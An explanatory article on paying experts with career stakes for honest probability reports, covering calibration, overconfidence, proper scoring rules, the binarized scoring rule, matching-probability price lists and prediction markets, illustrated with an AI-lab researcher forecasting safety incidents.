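# Paying for honest probabilities from experts with career stakes, from founders to AI laboratory staff

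## What elicitation, calibration and career stakes mean

Elicitation means getting a person to state the probability they actually hold. Investors, insurers, engineers and governments rely on it when a decision depends on an uncertain event that someone else knows more about. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) recounts that as early as 1906, W. Ernest Cooke, the Government Astronomer for Western Australia, urged forecasters to put a number beside each weather prediction.

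The people who know most about a risky venture, such as its founders, engineers and scientists, often own part of it, work for it or have tied their reputation to it. They can suffer for giving an unwelcome estimate of its chances, whereas a weather forecaster usually loses nothing by predicting rain.

A researcher at an AI company may privately believe there is a 20% chance of a serious safety incident at the firm within the next twelve months. She holds equity that would lose value if the incident happened, and her manager will read her answer. The firm's board, an insurer or a regulator would like to know her private estimate, but they see only the number she writes on the form, which may be different.

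### Belief and report

The researcher's belief, p, is the probability she privately holds, which is 20%. Outsiders see only her report, r, which is the probability she states and may be 20%, 5% or 50%.

They cannot recover p by waiting, either. On the subjectivist view, which Lichtenstein and colleagues adopt, a probability is a degree of belief, so there is no correct figure in the world to compare it with. If the year passes without an incident, reports of 5% and 20% both look reasonable. An incident would refute neither, because both allowed for it. One false proposition does not show that giving it 70% was a mistake, but a person who gives 70% to each of 10,000 independent propositions, of which only 25 turn out true, has plainly made one.

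### Calibration, and why it is not enough

The second person lacks calibration. Forecasters are calibrated if, over the long run, the events they give a probability of 20% happen about 20% of the time, those they give 80% happen about 80% of the time, and so on for every probability they use. They are overconfident if only 70% of the events they give 80% happen, and underconfident if 95% do.

A calibrated forecaster can still be nearly useless. In an invented example, three people estimate the probability of a serious incident at each of ten AI laboratories, and laboratories 1 and 2 then have one.

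| | Labs 1–2 (incident) | Labs 3–4 (none) | Labs 5–10 (none) | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Forecaster B | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Forecaster C | 75% | 25% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The Brier score, in the last column, is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an incident as 1 and no incident as 0, so lower is better. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) describes it as the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. Both are calculated by grouping events that received the same forecast into a bin. The calibration score is the average squared gap between a bin's forecast and the share of its events that happened. The refinement score is the average variance inside the bins, which is low when the events in each bin turned out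 alike.

Forecaster A gave each of the ten laboratories a 20% chance of an incident, and two had one, so A is perfectly calibrated. But A only restated the average, which doesn't help a regulator with one inspection team decide where to send it. Forecaster B is equally calibrated and narrows the search to four laboratories. Forecaster C is miscalibrated but the most useful of the three, because C's numbers separate the two laboratories that had an incident from the eight that did not.

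C's fault is also easier to repair. Anyone who has seen enough of C's forecasts can learn to read 75% as near-certainty and 25% as near-zero, but relabelling A's forecasts can't add knowledge that A never had. Foster and Hart prove that this kind of correction works in real time, by replacing each forecast with the frequency observed on earlier occasions when the forecaster gave the same number. They also recall Foster and Vohra's 1998 result that a mechanical procedure with no knowledge of meteorology can produce calibrated weather forecasts whatever the weather does. *On Individual Risk* (2014) therefore treats overall calibration as only a minimal "sanity check". In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) propose aiming for the sharpest forecast that calibration allows.

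The harder problem for the researcher with her single 20% forecast is that she has too few cases to measure her calibration. According to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), a trainer often needs 100 or more judgements from one person to estimate how miscalibrated that person is. Someone who answers ten questions a year about her own firm would need a decade. Asking her a hundred questions at once would not fully solve the problem. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, showed that an assessor who learns each outcome before making the next forecast should always expect to be calibrated. Without that feedback, and for events she regards as interchangeable, she should expect it only if she also regards the events as independent. Incidents at AI laboratories may well not be independent where the firms share methods and suppliers, and one common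 flaw could leave a whole batch of sensible 20% forecasts badly calibrated.

### Shading and sincere error

A stated probability can go wrong in two ways. The researcher may believe 20% but write 5% because her manager would rather see 5%. This is shading, which means knowingly reporting a probability above or below one's belief. She may also honestly report her belief of 20% when incidents in cases like hers happen 40% of the time, which is a sincere error.

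This distinction has a long history. Lichtenstein and colleagues take from Winkler and Murphy the idea that an assessment can be good because it expresses the assessor's true belief (and obeys the rules of probability), or because it reflects knowledge of the subject. More recently, *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) tests whether individual forecasters systematically misreport their expectations, and treats the accuracy of those expectations as a separate question.

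Misreporting and miscalibration can look identical from outside. If a large group of staff all report 5% on events that happen 20% of the time, half of them might believe 20% and be understating it, while the other half believe 5%. A chart of reports against outcomes would not show which were which. The two faults can also cancel out. If a researcher sincerely believes 10% when the right figure is 20%, and doubles her number to win a larger safety budget, her report is accurate, and paying her to be honest would make it worse.

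In principle, payment can correct shading at once, because the researcher already knows her honest number and needs only a reason to write it down. A payment scheme is incentive-compatible if, given stated assumptions, the honest report is her best choice. Formulas with this property exist, but one that works for people indifferent to risk may fail for people who dislike it (*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, 2026). The career stakes must also be small enough for the payment to outweigh them.

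Rewarding honesty doesn't correct sincere errors, because the expert is already reporting the probability they believe. Money could still help if the errors came from laziness. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested that possibility on 1,236 college students in Nairobi, using problems that people are known to get wrong. One asked for the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer, when 1% of women screened have it, the test detects 80% of cancers and it gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. The answer is about 7.8%, and most people guess far too high. Some students could earn a bonus of $1.30 and others $130, which was more than a month's income for the typical participant. The larger bonus raised the time students spent by about 40%, but in five of the six tasks it had no measurable effect on how often they made errors, and between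 40% and 90% of answers were still wrong. Researchers polled beforehand had expected the larger bonus to improve performance by 25%.

The students had to solve short puzzles on the spot. A laboratory employee with a month to prepare could put extra effort into reading incident logs or talking to colleagues, so payment might improve the employee's beliefs as well as encourage an honest report. But the Nairobi results give little reason to expect that more money would help someone who doesn't know how to think about the problem.

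Feedback, data or training can correct a sincere error, but their record is uneven. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that weather forecasters were well calibrated and suggested that the likely reason was several years of daily practice. Telling people the outcome after each trial seems not to be enough. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* cites earlier studies in which neither this feedback nor proper scoring rules (payment formulas that reward the honest report) improved calibration. The dominant training programmes combine instruction with feedback on the person's own pattern of errors. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) got good results from training, but the skill carried over only modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, reported that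 probability training, teamwork and grouping top performers together improved both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared 214 trained with 199 untrained newcomers to the same tournament and found no reliable gain in accuracy from training. Training probably helps somewhat, mostly on questions like those people practised on.

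The experiment in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* separates calibration from knowledge unusually well. Three hundred novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells, before and after seeing the predictions of an AI model that was right 94% of the time. One group saw probabilities more cautious than the model's accuracy warranted, another saw calibrated probabilities, and the third saw only yes-or-no answers. In the final test, without the AI, every participant could win a $4 bonus, with a chance that depended on their Brier score. Only the group that had seen the cautious probabilities became better calibrated, and its calibration error fell by about a third. Its members had learned to be less sure of themselves, but they did not improve more than the others at telling the cells apart. The other two groups stayed about as miscalibrated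 as before, even though they were offered the same bonus.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

Overconfidence is the most studied sincere error. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three meanings of the word.

*Overestimation* is expecting a better result than the actual one. For example, a student thinks she answered five quiz questions correctly but answered only three, or a laboratory's staff expect one serious incident across their next ten projects and three happen.

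*Overprecision* is giving ranges that are too narrow for one's actual accuracy. When experimenters ask people for a range that has a 90% chance of containing some quantity, such as the length of the Nile, the ranges contain the true value less than half the time. An engineer who gives "two to four" as her 90% range for next year's security breaches is overprecise if her yearly ranges contain the true number only half the time, whether the misses fall above or below the range.

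*Overplacement* is ranking oneself too high relative to others, as when a student believes her score was the best in the class but half the class beat her. If employees at each of ten laboratories rank their own as the safest, at least nine of the groups are wrong.

These errors often go in opposite directions. On hard tasks people tend to overestimate their own performance but believe that they did worse than others; on easy tasks the pattern reverses. Moore and Healy attribute this to imperfect information, not vanity or wishful thinking. People know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so they rely on their prior expectations, especially when judging others. Suppose everyone expects to get five questions out of ten right, but the quiz is so hard that everyone gets two. A student who vaguely senses that she did badly might estimate her own score at three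 and the average at four. She has made reasonable use of poor information, but has still overestimated her score and underplaced herself relative to others.

Laboratory staff therefore may not understate a risk, even though people in general are overconfident. Moore and Healy cite evidence that people overestimate the probability of rare dangers, such as injury in a terrorist attack, but also think rare events are less likely to happen to them than to others. If serious incidents are rare, a researcher may overestimate the risk at her own firm and still believe the firm is safer than its competitors.

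A single yes-or-no forecast can't distinguish optimism from overconfidence. If an expert gives a 20% chance to incidents that happen 40% of the time, she is giving an 80% chance to safety and is right only 60% of the time. Her forecast is both too optimistic and too confident. Asking her to estimate the number of incidents, with a range, can separate the two errors.

### Three kinds of career stake

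A career stake is any gain or loss in pay, equity, employment or standing that depends on the event or the report. The researcher has three kinds of stake, which need different remedies.

Her equity is *money that depends on the event*. It loses value if the incident happens, whatever probability she reported, so on its own it gives her no reason to misreport. It becomes a problem once somebody pays her for the forecast, because she may then shade her report so that the payment insures her shares. A payment that arrives when her shares collapse is worth more to her than the same sum in a good year. Equity may also bias her belief by making good news about the firm easier to accept, in which case she would honestly report a mistaken probability.

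Her manager's reaction is a *reward that depends on the report*. He reacts when he reads her answer, months before anyone knows whether the incident will happen, and his reaction can push her probability up or down. A manager with a product to launch may prefer 5%, while the head of a safety team that is asking for more staff may prefer 40%. Anonymity addresses this stake if the researcher trusts it, but it does not affect her equity.

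The third kind is *influence over decisions made from the report*. If the board will delay a release whenever the average estimate passes 30%, a researcher who wants the delay has a reason to write 50%, even if her estimate is anonymous. She may want the delay for everyone's sake rather than her own. Influence also makes the forecast's accuracy harder to judge, because a high estimate that leads to a delay may prevent the incident and then look like a false alarm.

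Paying for a forecast can make matters worse when the forecaster's own conduct affects the outcome. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) examines a simple form of the problem. A subject answers a question, then states the probability that his answer is right, and earns more the higher the probability he gave to the actual result. If he is unsure which answer is right but knows one that is wrong, he can give the wrong one on purpose and confidently predict that it is wrong. The researcher works inside the firm whose safety she is forecasting, so paying her for foreseeing an incident must not give her a reason to let one happen.

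## Scoring rules that make the honest probability pay best

A scoring rule is a formula that sets a forecaster's payment based on the probability she reports and what then happens. Suppose the board offers the researcher up to $100, payable at the end of the year, for her estimate of the chance that the firm has a serious incident that year. A simple formula would pay her in proportion to the probability she gave to the actual outcome. If she reported 20%, she would earn $20 if there was an incident and $80 if there wasn't.

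Under this formula she earns the most on average by reporting 0%, even though she believes the probability is 20%. She expects an honest report to earn 0.2 × $20 + 0.8 × $80 = $68. A report of 0% would earn nothing after an incident and $100 after a quiet year, for an average of $80. Each percentage point she takes off her report costs her a dollar if there is an incident and earns her a dollar if there isn't, and she thinks a quiet year is four times as likely. By the same reasoning, anyone whose belief is above 50% should report 100%, so the board learns only which side of 50% each person is on.

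The linear rule also rewards exaggeration when there are more than two outcomes. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, imagines a friend who believes tomorrow has a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. She expects a score of 0.54 if she reports those probabilities and 0.70 if she claims to be certain of sun. The flaw is easy to miss. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, point out that a score some meteorologists proposed for weather forecasts in 1999 closely resembles the linear rule and has the same flaw.

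A scoring rule is *proper* if no report gives the forecaster a higher expected payment than the honest one, whatever she believes. It is *strictly proper* if every other report gives her a lower expected payment. Gneiting and Raftery trace the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968, and the idea at least as far back as a 1952 paper by Good.

### The quadratic rule

The best-known strictly proper rule pays the following shares of the stake, where r is the report:

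- if the event happens: 1 − (1 − r)²
- if it does not: 1 − r²

Each payment is the full stake minus the squared error of the forecast. This rule comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, who wanted to grade forecasters, not pay them. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), he complained that grading schemes tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", because it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to predict the weather. He wanted a scheme that could not influence the forecaster in an undesirable way. His score ran from 0 (best) to 2, twice the range of the modern version, because he added the squared error for rain to the squared error for no rain. In his example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. Forecasting 30% every time would score 0.42, and forecasting 20% every time would score a slightly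 worse 0.44. The actual forecasts, which varied between occasions, scored 0.19.

The proof that honesty pays best takes three lines. A forecaster with belief p who reports r expects to receive this share of the stake:

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)(1 − r²)

= 1 − p + 2pr − r²

= 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

Her report appears only in the last term, (r − p)², the square of the distance between her report and her belief. Misreporting lowers her expected payment by this amount. The term is zero only when r = p, so she does best by reporting her belief.

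For the researcher, who believes 20%, a $100 stake works out as follows.

| Report | Payment after an incident | Payment after a quiet year | Expected payment | Cost of misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.00 | $100.00 | $80.00 | $4.00 |
| 5% | $9.75 | $99.75 | $81.75 | $2.25 |
| 10% | $19.00 | $99.00 | $83.00 | $1.00 |
| 15% | $27.75 | $97.75 | $83.75 | $0.25 |
| 20% | $36.00 | $96.00 | $84.00 | $0.00 |
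| 50% | $75.00 | $75.00 | $75.00 | $9.00 |

Under the quadratic rule, unlike the linear rule, the amounts she gains or loses by raising her report depend on its current level. Moving from 5% to 6% earns her $1.89 more if an incident occurs and 11 cents less if it doesn't, which is a good trade if she believes the probability is 20%. As her report rises, the possible gain shrinks and the possible loss grows, until at 20% the two balance when weighted by her probabilities.

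### Why small lies are cheap

If the researcher believes the risk is 20% but reports 5%, she loses only $2.25, and the board is given a quarter of her real estimate. Lowering her report by the first percentage point costs her one cent. The cost grows with the square of the distance between her report and her real estimate, so almost any outside reason to shade the report by a small amount will outweigh it.

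Suppose her manager's goodwill is worth 30 cents to her for every percentage point she takes off her number. Going from 20% to 19% costs her one cent in expected payment and gains her 30 cents' worth of goodwill. Each further point costs more than the last. Going from 6% to 5% costs 29 cents, and the next point would cost 31. She therefore stops at 5%, having given up $2.25 in expected payment for $4.50 worth of goodwill. The board would need a stake of $1,500 to limit her shading to one point, and no finite stake would remove it.

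These small sums also give her little reason to research the forecast. A forecaster who honestly reports a probability p expects to receive 1 − p(1 − p) of the stake, so the quadratic rule pays more, on average, to people who can justify a confident answer: $75 for a belief of 50%, $84 for 20% and about $99 for 1%. Suppose the researcher is at 20% and could spend a weekend reading incident logs, which she expects would give her a two-thirds chance of moving to 5% and a one-third chance of moving to 50%. Her expected payment would rise from $84 to $88.50, and few people would give up a weekend for an extra $4.50.

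Other proper rules can pay more for research. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) shows that proper rules differ in how strongly they reward an expert for refining her estimate. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* finds that when payments must stay within fixed limits, the strongest reward for research comes from a rule with two bets, one for reports below the starting estimate and one for reports above it. If the starting estimate is 20%, the board could pay $100 after a quiet year and nothing after an incident for any report below 20%, and $75 after a quiet year and $100 after an incident for any report above it. The weekend would then be worth $12.50 to the researcher. But reports of 5% and 15% would earn her the same, so she would have no reason to tell the board which one she had reached, and the board would get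 a less reliable number.

### Scoring rules as menus of bets

Leonard Savage explained in 1971 what all proper rules have in common. Healy's lecture slides, *ExpEcon Methods* (2026), build up the idea from two bets, one paying $100 if the event happens and the other paying $100 if it doesn't. Someone who cares only about the average payment will bet on the event if her belief is above 50% and against it if her belief is below, so her choice reveals only which side of 50% she is on. If the menu also offers a guaranteed $75, she will take that when her belief is between 25% and 75%. Each added option narrows down her belief further.

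The quadratic rule is a menu of bets, one for each report. Reporting 20% means choosing the bet that pays $36 after an incident and $96 after a quiet year. Each bet is a straight line on a graph of expected payment against belief. A menu elicits honest reports if the line for each report is the highest one at the matching belief. By Savage's theorem, this happens exactly when the lines are tangents to a convex curve, which bends upwards like a bowl. Such a curve never falls below its tangents. A person who picks the bet meant for a different belief drops from the curve to a lower line, and the size of the drop is the expected payment lost by misreporting.

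*Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits McCarthy with the first general characterisation of proper scoring rules, published in 1956 for events with a finite number of outcomes. In the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, Gneiting and Raftery (2007) gave a rigorous version of Savage's result and extended it to forecasts of almost any kind.

Any strictly convex curve produces a strictly proper rule, so there are infinitely many such rules. The more sharply the curve bends at a given belief, the more a small lie there reduces the expert's expected payment. But when payments must stay between zero and a fixed maximum, the curve's slope can change only by a limited amount between 0% and 100%, so a larger penalty for small lies at some beliefs means a smaller one at others. Healy shows that the quadratic rule, whose curve bends equally everywhere, makes the smallest of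 these penalties as large as the payment limits allow. Increasing the penalty at every belief requires a higher maximum payment.

### The logarithmic rule and rare events

The logarithmic rule, which Good proposed in 1952, scores the forecaster by the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome: ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it doesn't. Her expected score is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Its slope, p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), is zero only at r = p, so this rule is strictly proper too. The score is never positive, so an organiser would multiply it by a sum of money and add a fixed fee, neither of which changes the best report.

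Under the logarithmic rule, an expert who believes p but reports r has an expected loss of p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)) units of score, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This loss depends heavily on the ratio between belief and report, whereas the loss under the quadratic rule depends only on the difference. The table compares a quadratic rule with a $100 stake and a logarithmic rule at $50 per unit of score. These amounts make the expected losses nearly equal around 50%.

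| Belief | Report | Quadratic cost | Logarithmic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | $1.00 | $1.02 |
| 20% | 5% | $2.25 | $6.99 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.8 cents | 70 cents |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.8 cents | 34 cents |
| 1% | 0% | 1 cent | unlimited |
| 0.1% | 0% | 0.01 cents | unlimited |

An insurer would care a great deal whether an accident has a 1% or a 0.1% chance, because the fair premium differs by a factor of ten. Under the quadratic rule, an expert who believes 1% but reports 0.1% earns, on average, less than a cent less than if she had reported honestly. Under the logarithmic rule, she loses 70 cents on average, because the false report earns her 45 cents more if nothing happens but $115 less if the accident occurs.

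Gneiting and Raftery describe a result that explains this difference. Any proper rule is equivalent to a weighted set of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to delay a release if the risk exceeds 1%, 10% or 50%. The quadratic rule gives every threshold q the same weight, while the logarithmic rule gives it a weight of 1/(q(1 − q)), which is 4 at 50%, about 101 at 1% and about 1,001 at 0.1%. A board that would act on a small risk therefore has a good reason to prefer the logarithmic rule.

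Its drawback is the unlimited penalty. Someone who reports 0% for an event that then happens scores minus infinity, and no employer could collect that fine. Capping the losses would spoil the rule, since anyone whose belief was low enough would then do best by reporting 0%. A better solution is for the board to accept only reports between 0.1% and 99.9% and add a fixed fee of $346. No payment is then negative, and everyone with a belief in that range still does best by reporting it honestly.

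The board then has to budget about $346 per person to create that 70-cent incentive. Under a quadratic rule with the same maximum payment, the same lie would cost the expert less than 3 cents, so the logarithmic rule is still about 25 times stronger at a belief of 1%. The logarithmic rule is weaker in the middle of the scale, where reporting 40% instead of 50% costs $1.02, compared with $3.46 under this quadratic rule.

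When a question has more than two possible answers, the logarithmic rule and its rescaled versions are the only strictly proper rules that score a forecaster solely on the probability she gave to the outcome that happened. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) also notes that, if the events are independent, ranking forecasters by their total logarithmic score is the same as ranking them by the probability each gave to the whole sequence of outcomes.

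### How risk aversion pulls reports towards 50%

The proofs above assume that the forecaster is risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about her average payment. Most people would accept a lower average payment to reduce the risk of a low one. Under the quadratic rule, they can do this by reporting a probability closer to 50%, because a report of exactly 50% pays $75 whatever happens.

Suppose the researcher values money by its square root, so that $100 is worth only twice as much to her as $25. She chooses r to maximise

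p√(1 − (1 − r)²) + (1 − p)√(1 − r²).

If she believes the probability is 20%, her best report is about 26%. Compared with honestly reporting 20%, this raises her payment after an incident from $36 to about $45 and lowers her payment after a quiet year from $96 to about $93. Her average payment falls by 36 cents, but the gap between the two payments narrows from $60 to $48.

The distortion is proportionally much larger for rare events. A person with the same attitude to money who believes the probability is 5% does best by reporting about 10.5%, and one who believes it is 1% does best by reporting about 3.6%. A board that used the quadratic rule to ask about unlikely disasters could receive probabilities more than three times too high from people who had no wish to mislead it. If its staff also wanted to please their managers, the two distortions would partly cancel, and the board could not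 separate them.

Dislike of losses has a similar effect when a rule can produce negative payments. In *Lossed in translation*, Offerman and Palley propose shrinking the negative payments of a quadratic rule by a factor that reflects how much more strongly people feel losses than gains. They take a standard value for this factor from earlier experiments, so the correction works to the extent that respondents resemble the people in those experiments.

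Correcting for risk aversion raises the same difficulty. If the board knew that the researcher valued money by its square root, it could pay her the square of the quadratic score, and she would again do best by reporting 20%. It could also estimate her attitude to risk from separate choices between lotteries and adjust her answer. Savage suggested keeping payments small, since people are nearly risk-neutral about small sums. But with a $1 stake, reporting 5% instead of 20% would cost her about two cents.

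No formula for money payments can avoid this problem. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* cites a 2011 result by Lambert about rules that pay a fixed sum for each combination of report and outcome. If such a rule works across a broad range of attitudes to risk, it can generally reveal only whether the expert thinks the event is more likely than not. To learn the exact probability from people whose attitudes to risk are unknown, the organiser has to add a lottery.

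### The binarized scoring rule

Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, pay respondents in chances of winning a fixed prize. Healy traces the idea through Savage's 1971 paper to a 1961 paper by C. Smith. With a $100 prize, the researcher's case would work as follows.

1. She reports a probability r.
2. At the end of the year, the board calculates her squared error, which is (1 − r)² after an incident and r² after a quiet year.
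3. The board draws a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
4. She wins the $100 if her error is smaller than the random number, and otherwise gets nothing.

If she reports 20% and there is no incident, her error is 0.04, and she has a 96% chance of winning because the random number will exceed her error 96% of the time. If there is an incident, her error is 0.64 and her chance of winning is 36%. These chances match the quadratic payments in the earlier table, with percentage points in place of dollars. Since she believes an incident has a 20% chance, her overall chance of winning is 0.2 × 36% + 0.8 × 96% = 84%.

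Risk aversion no longer matters, because she can receive only $100 or nothing. Whether she values money by its square root or in any other way, she is better off with a higher chance of the $100. Reporting 26%, which used to protect her against a poor payment, now only lowers her chance of winning to 83.6%. In Hossain and Okui's own experiments, reports were closer to the true probabilities under this rule than under the quadratic rule.

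Hossain and Okui point out that the binarized rule can work even for people who violate the standard theory of choice under risk. But it still requires the researcher to combine two kinds of uncertainty. Her 20% is a personal judgement, while the 36% and 96% come from a random draw with known odds. She has to multiply and add them as if they were the same kind of number, and care only about the total. Healy calls this assumption subjective-objective reduction, and describes the experimental evidence for it as mostly negative, except in studies of scoring rules themselves. He also proves that if honesty is a person's best choice under every rescaled version of the binarized quadratic rule, she must be combining the chances in this way.

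The old distortion can return if the researcher considers her chances of winning after an incident and after a quiet year separately, instead of combining them. She may then feel that going from no chance of winning to a 36% chance matters more than going from 60% to 96%. If she values chances by their square root, the calculation is the same as for money, and her best report is again 26%. The binarized rule replaces the assumption that she values dollars evenly with the assumption that she values chances evenly. The new assumption is easier to defend, since there is no obvious reason to prefer one percentage point of winning chance to another.

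She must also trust the board to draw the number fairly and to pay, and the $100 must be worth as much to her after an incident as after a quiet year. That may not be true if she owns shares in the firm. The binarized rule also doesn't increase the penalty for small lies. Reporting 5% when she believes 20% lowers her chance of winning the $100 by 2.25 percentage points, an expected loss of $2.25, so a manager whose goodwill is worth a few dollars to her can still change her answer.

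## Betting games that reveal a probability through choices

Under the binarized rule, honesty is the researcher's best choice only if she treats her own 20% estimate the same way she treats the known odds of a random draw. A *matching bet* doesn't require this assumption. She chooses between two ways of winning the same prize, and repeats the choice at different odds until her preference changes.

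The board gives her a list of 100 rows. Option A is always a bet on the incident, while option B is a lottery whose chance of winning rises by one percentage point per row.

| Row | Option A | Option B | Her choice if she believes 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 if there is an incident | $100 with a 1% chance | A |
| 10 | $100 if there is an incident | $100 with a 10% chance | A |
| 19 | $100 if there is an incident | $100 with a 19% chance | A |
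| 20 | $100 if there is an incident | $100 with a 20% chance | either |
| 21 | $100 if there is an incident | $100 with a 21% chance | B |
| 100 | $100 if there is an incident | $100 for certain | B |

The board then draws one row at random and gives her the option she chose on it. Both options pay at the end of the year, so she can't get her money sooner by choosing the lottery. The row where she switches from A to B is her report.

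Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2022), in *Belief elicitation when more than money matters*, trace the idea to Smith's 1961 paper and say that Ducharme and Donnell first used it in 1973. Economists still use several names for it, including "matching probabilities".

### Why switching at the belief is best

Suppose the researcher believes 20% but switches at 5% to please her manager. Her answers change only which option she holds on each row, not the odds, so on rows 6 to 19 she holds a lottery with a 6% to 19% chance of winning instead of a bet she thinks has a 20% chance. If the board draws one of those rows, she is worse off, and if it draws any other row, the lie makes no difference. Exaggerating fails for the same reason, since switching at 50% would leave her with the bet on the incident on rows where the lottery has better odds.

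To find the cost of a lie, let the lottery's chance take any value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. With probability r, the draw falls below her report and she holds the bet on the event, which she expects to win with probability p. With probability 1 − r, it falls above her report and she holds a lottery with an average chance of (1 + r)/2. Her overall chance of winning is therefore

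rp + (1 − r)(1 + r)/2

= (1 + p²)/2 − (r − p)²/2.

Only the last term depends on her report, and it is zero when r = p. Misreporting reduces her chance of winning the prize by (r − p)²/2. If she believes the probability is 20%, reporting 20% gives her a 52% chance of the $100. Reporting 5% gives her a 50.875% chance, which lowers her expected winnings by about $1.13.

That is half the cost of the same lie under the binarized rule. If her manager's goodwill is still worth 30 cents to her for every point she takes off her report, she now does best by reporting 0%, which costs her $2 and earns her $6 worth of goodwill. The board would have to double the prize to bring her report back up to 5%.

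The penalty is weaker, but the board needs to assume less about her. It assumes only that she prefers the better option on each row and doesn't prefer a set of choices that leaves her worse off on some rows and better off on none. Healy shows that these assumptions are enough to make the list incentive-compatible, however she feels about risk and whether or not she can combine personal and known probabilities.

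The proof also holds if the board draws some rows more often than others, which helps with rare events. To learn about an accident with a chance of around 1%, the board could use 100 rows from 0.1% to 10%. Reporting 0.1% instead of 1% would then cost about 4 cents, ten times as much as on the full list. People who believe the chance is above 10% would choose the bet on every row, so the board would learn only that their estimate is above 10%.

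It also matters which event the list pays on. A researcher who reports a 20% chance of an incident has a 68% chance of winning if one happens and a 48% chance if none does, so she has a small reason to welcome one. The board can remove that reason by changing option A to "$100 if there is no incident". She then switches at 80%, and her chance of winning is 98% if there is no incident and 18% if there is one.

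### Lists, auctions and single numbers

Filling in a hundred rows is tedious, but two shorter versions provide the same incentives. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* calls them "declarative" and "clock", and takes both from a 2009 paper by Edi Karni.

In the declarative version, the researcher states a single number and the board then draws the lottery's chance of winning. If that chance is above her number, she gets the lottery. Otherwise, she gets the bet on the incident. In the clock version, she bids against a computer in an auction. The displayed chance climbs from zero, and the computer drops out at a point drawn in advance. If the computer drops out first, she gets the bet on the incident. If she drops out first, she gets a lottery whose chance of winning is the computer's drop-out point.

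A single number is the quickest response to give, but this method is the hardest to explain. A respondent may treat her number as an opening offer in a negotiation and adjust it to get a better deal, although it has no effect on the odds she faces. Benoît and colleagues described the draw as a bag with an unknown number of white balls, told participants that an accurate answer would maximise their chance of winning, and required them to answer five review questions correctly before continuing. Five of about 620 students gave up at that page. In a separate experiment that used a written list in steps of two percentage points, only 4 of 196 students made inconsistent choices, such as switching to the lottery and back.

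Those figures can't be used to rank the two versions, because they count different failures. But a list has the advantage of making some confusion visible. If the answers on it are inconsistent, the board knows not to rely on them, whereas a single number from a confused respondent still looks plausible.

Experiments by Healy and Kagel, some of them preliminary, compared a price list with the binarized rule on questions whose correct answers were known. When the answer was 60%, 92% of participants got it right with the list and 97% with the binarized rule. When it was 50%, 92% got it right with the list and 85% with the binarized rule. For participants who saw no details of the payment scheme, the figures were 92% and 94%. In an online follow-up with about 100 people per group, 92% of those shown the list passed a comprehension test, compared with 86% of those shown the binarized rule and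 98% of those shown no details. The list is therefore not clearly easier in practice, despite its weaker assumptions. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, also found that information about the binarized rule's incentives made reports less truthful, though Healy did not replicate their result.

### What ordinary bets and market prices reveal

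Most bets outside laboratory experiments offer a price that people can take or leave. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the firm has an incident. If the researcher cares only about her average winnings and would buy the ticket at $15 but not at $30, she believes the probability of an incident is between 15% and 30%. If she dislikes risk, these thresholds move, and she may refuse a $15 ticket even if she thinks the probability is 20%. She may also refuse because she suspects the seller knows more than she does.

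The size of her stake alone doesn't reveal her probability, because it also depends on how cautious she is. Someone who maximises the average logarithm of her wealth would spend about 11% of it on $10 tickets if she believed the probability was 20%, and about 22% if she believed it was 30%. An observer who saw her spend 11% could not tell whether she believed 20% or was a more cautious person who believed 30%. Some people also enjoy betting. Belleza, Cavalcanti and Da Mata (2026) model online betting in *Overconfidence and Financial Behavior in Online Betting Markets* and find that when this enjoyment is substantial, more accurate beliefs have only a limited effect on how much people bet.

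In a prediction market, people trade such tickets, and observers often read the price as the group's probability. Charles Manski objected to this reading in 2006. Suppose every trader has $100 to spend, cares only about average winnings and keeps the same opinion whatever the price. Suppose also that a ticket paying $1 trades at 20 cents. A trader who believes the chance is above 20% buys 500 tickets. A trader who believes it is lower sells 125, because each sale puts 80 cents at risk. Purchases and sales balance only if there are four sellers for every buyer, which means 80% of the traders believe the chance is below 20%.

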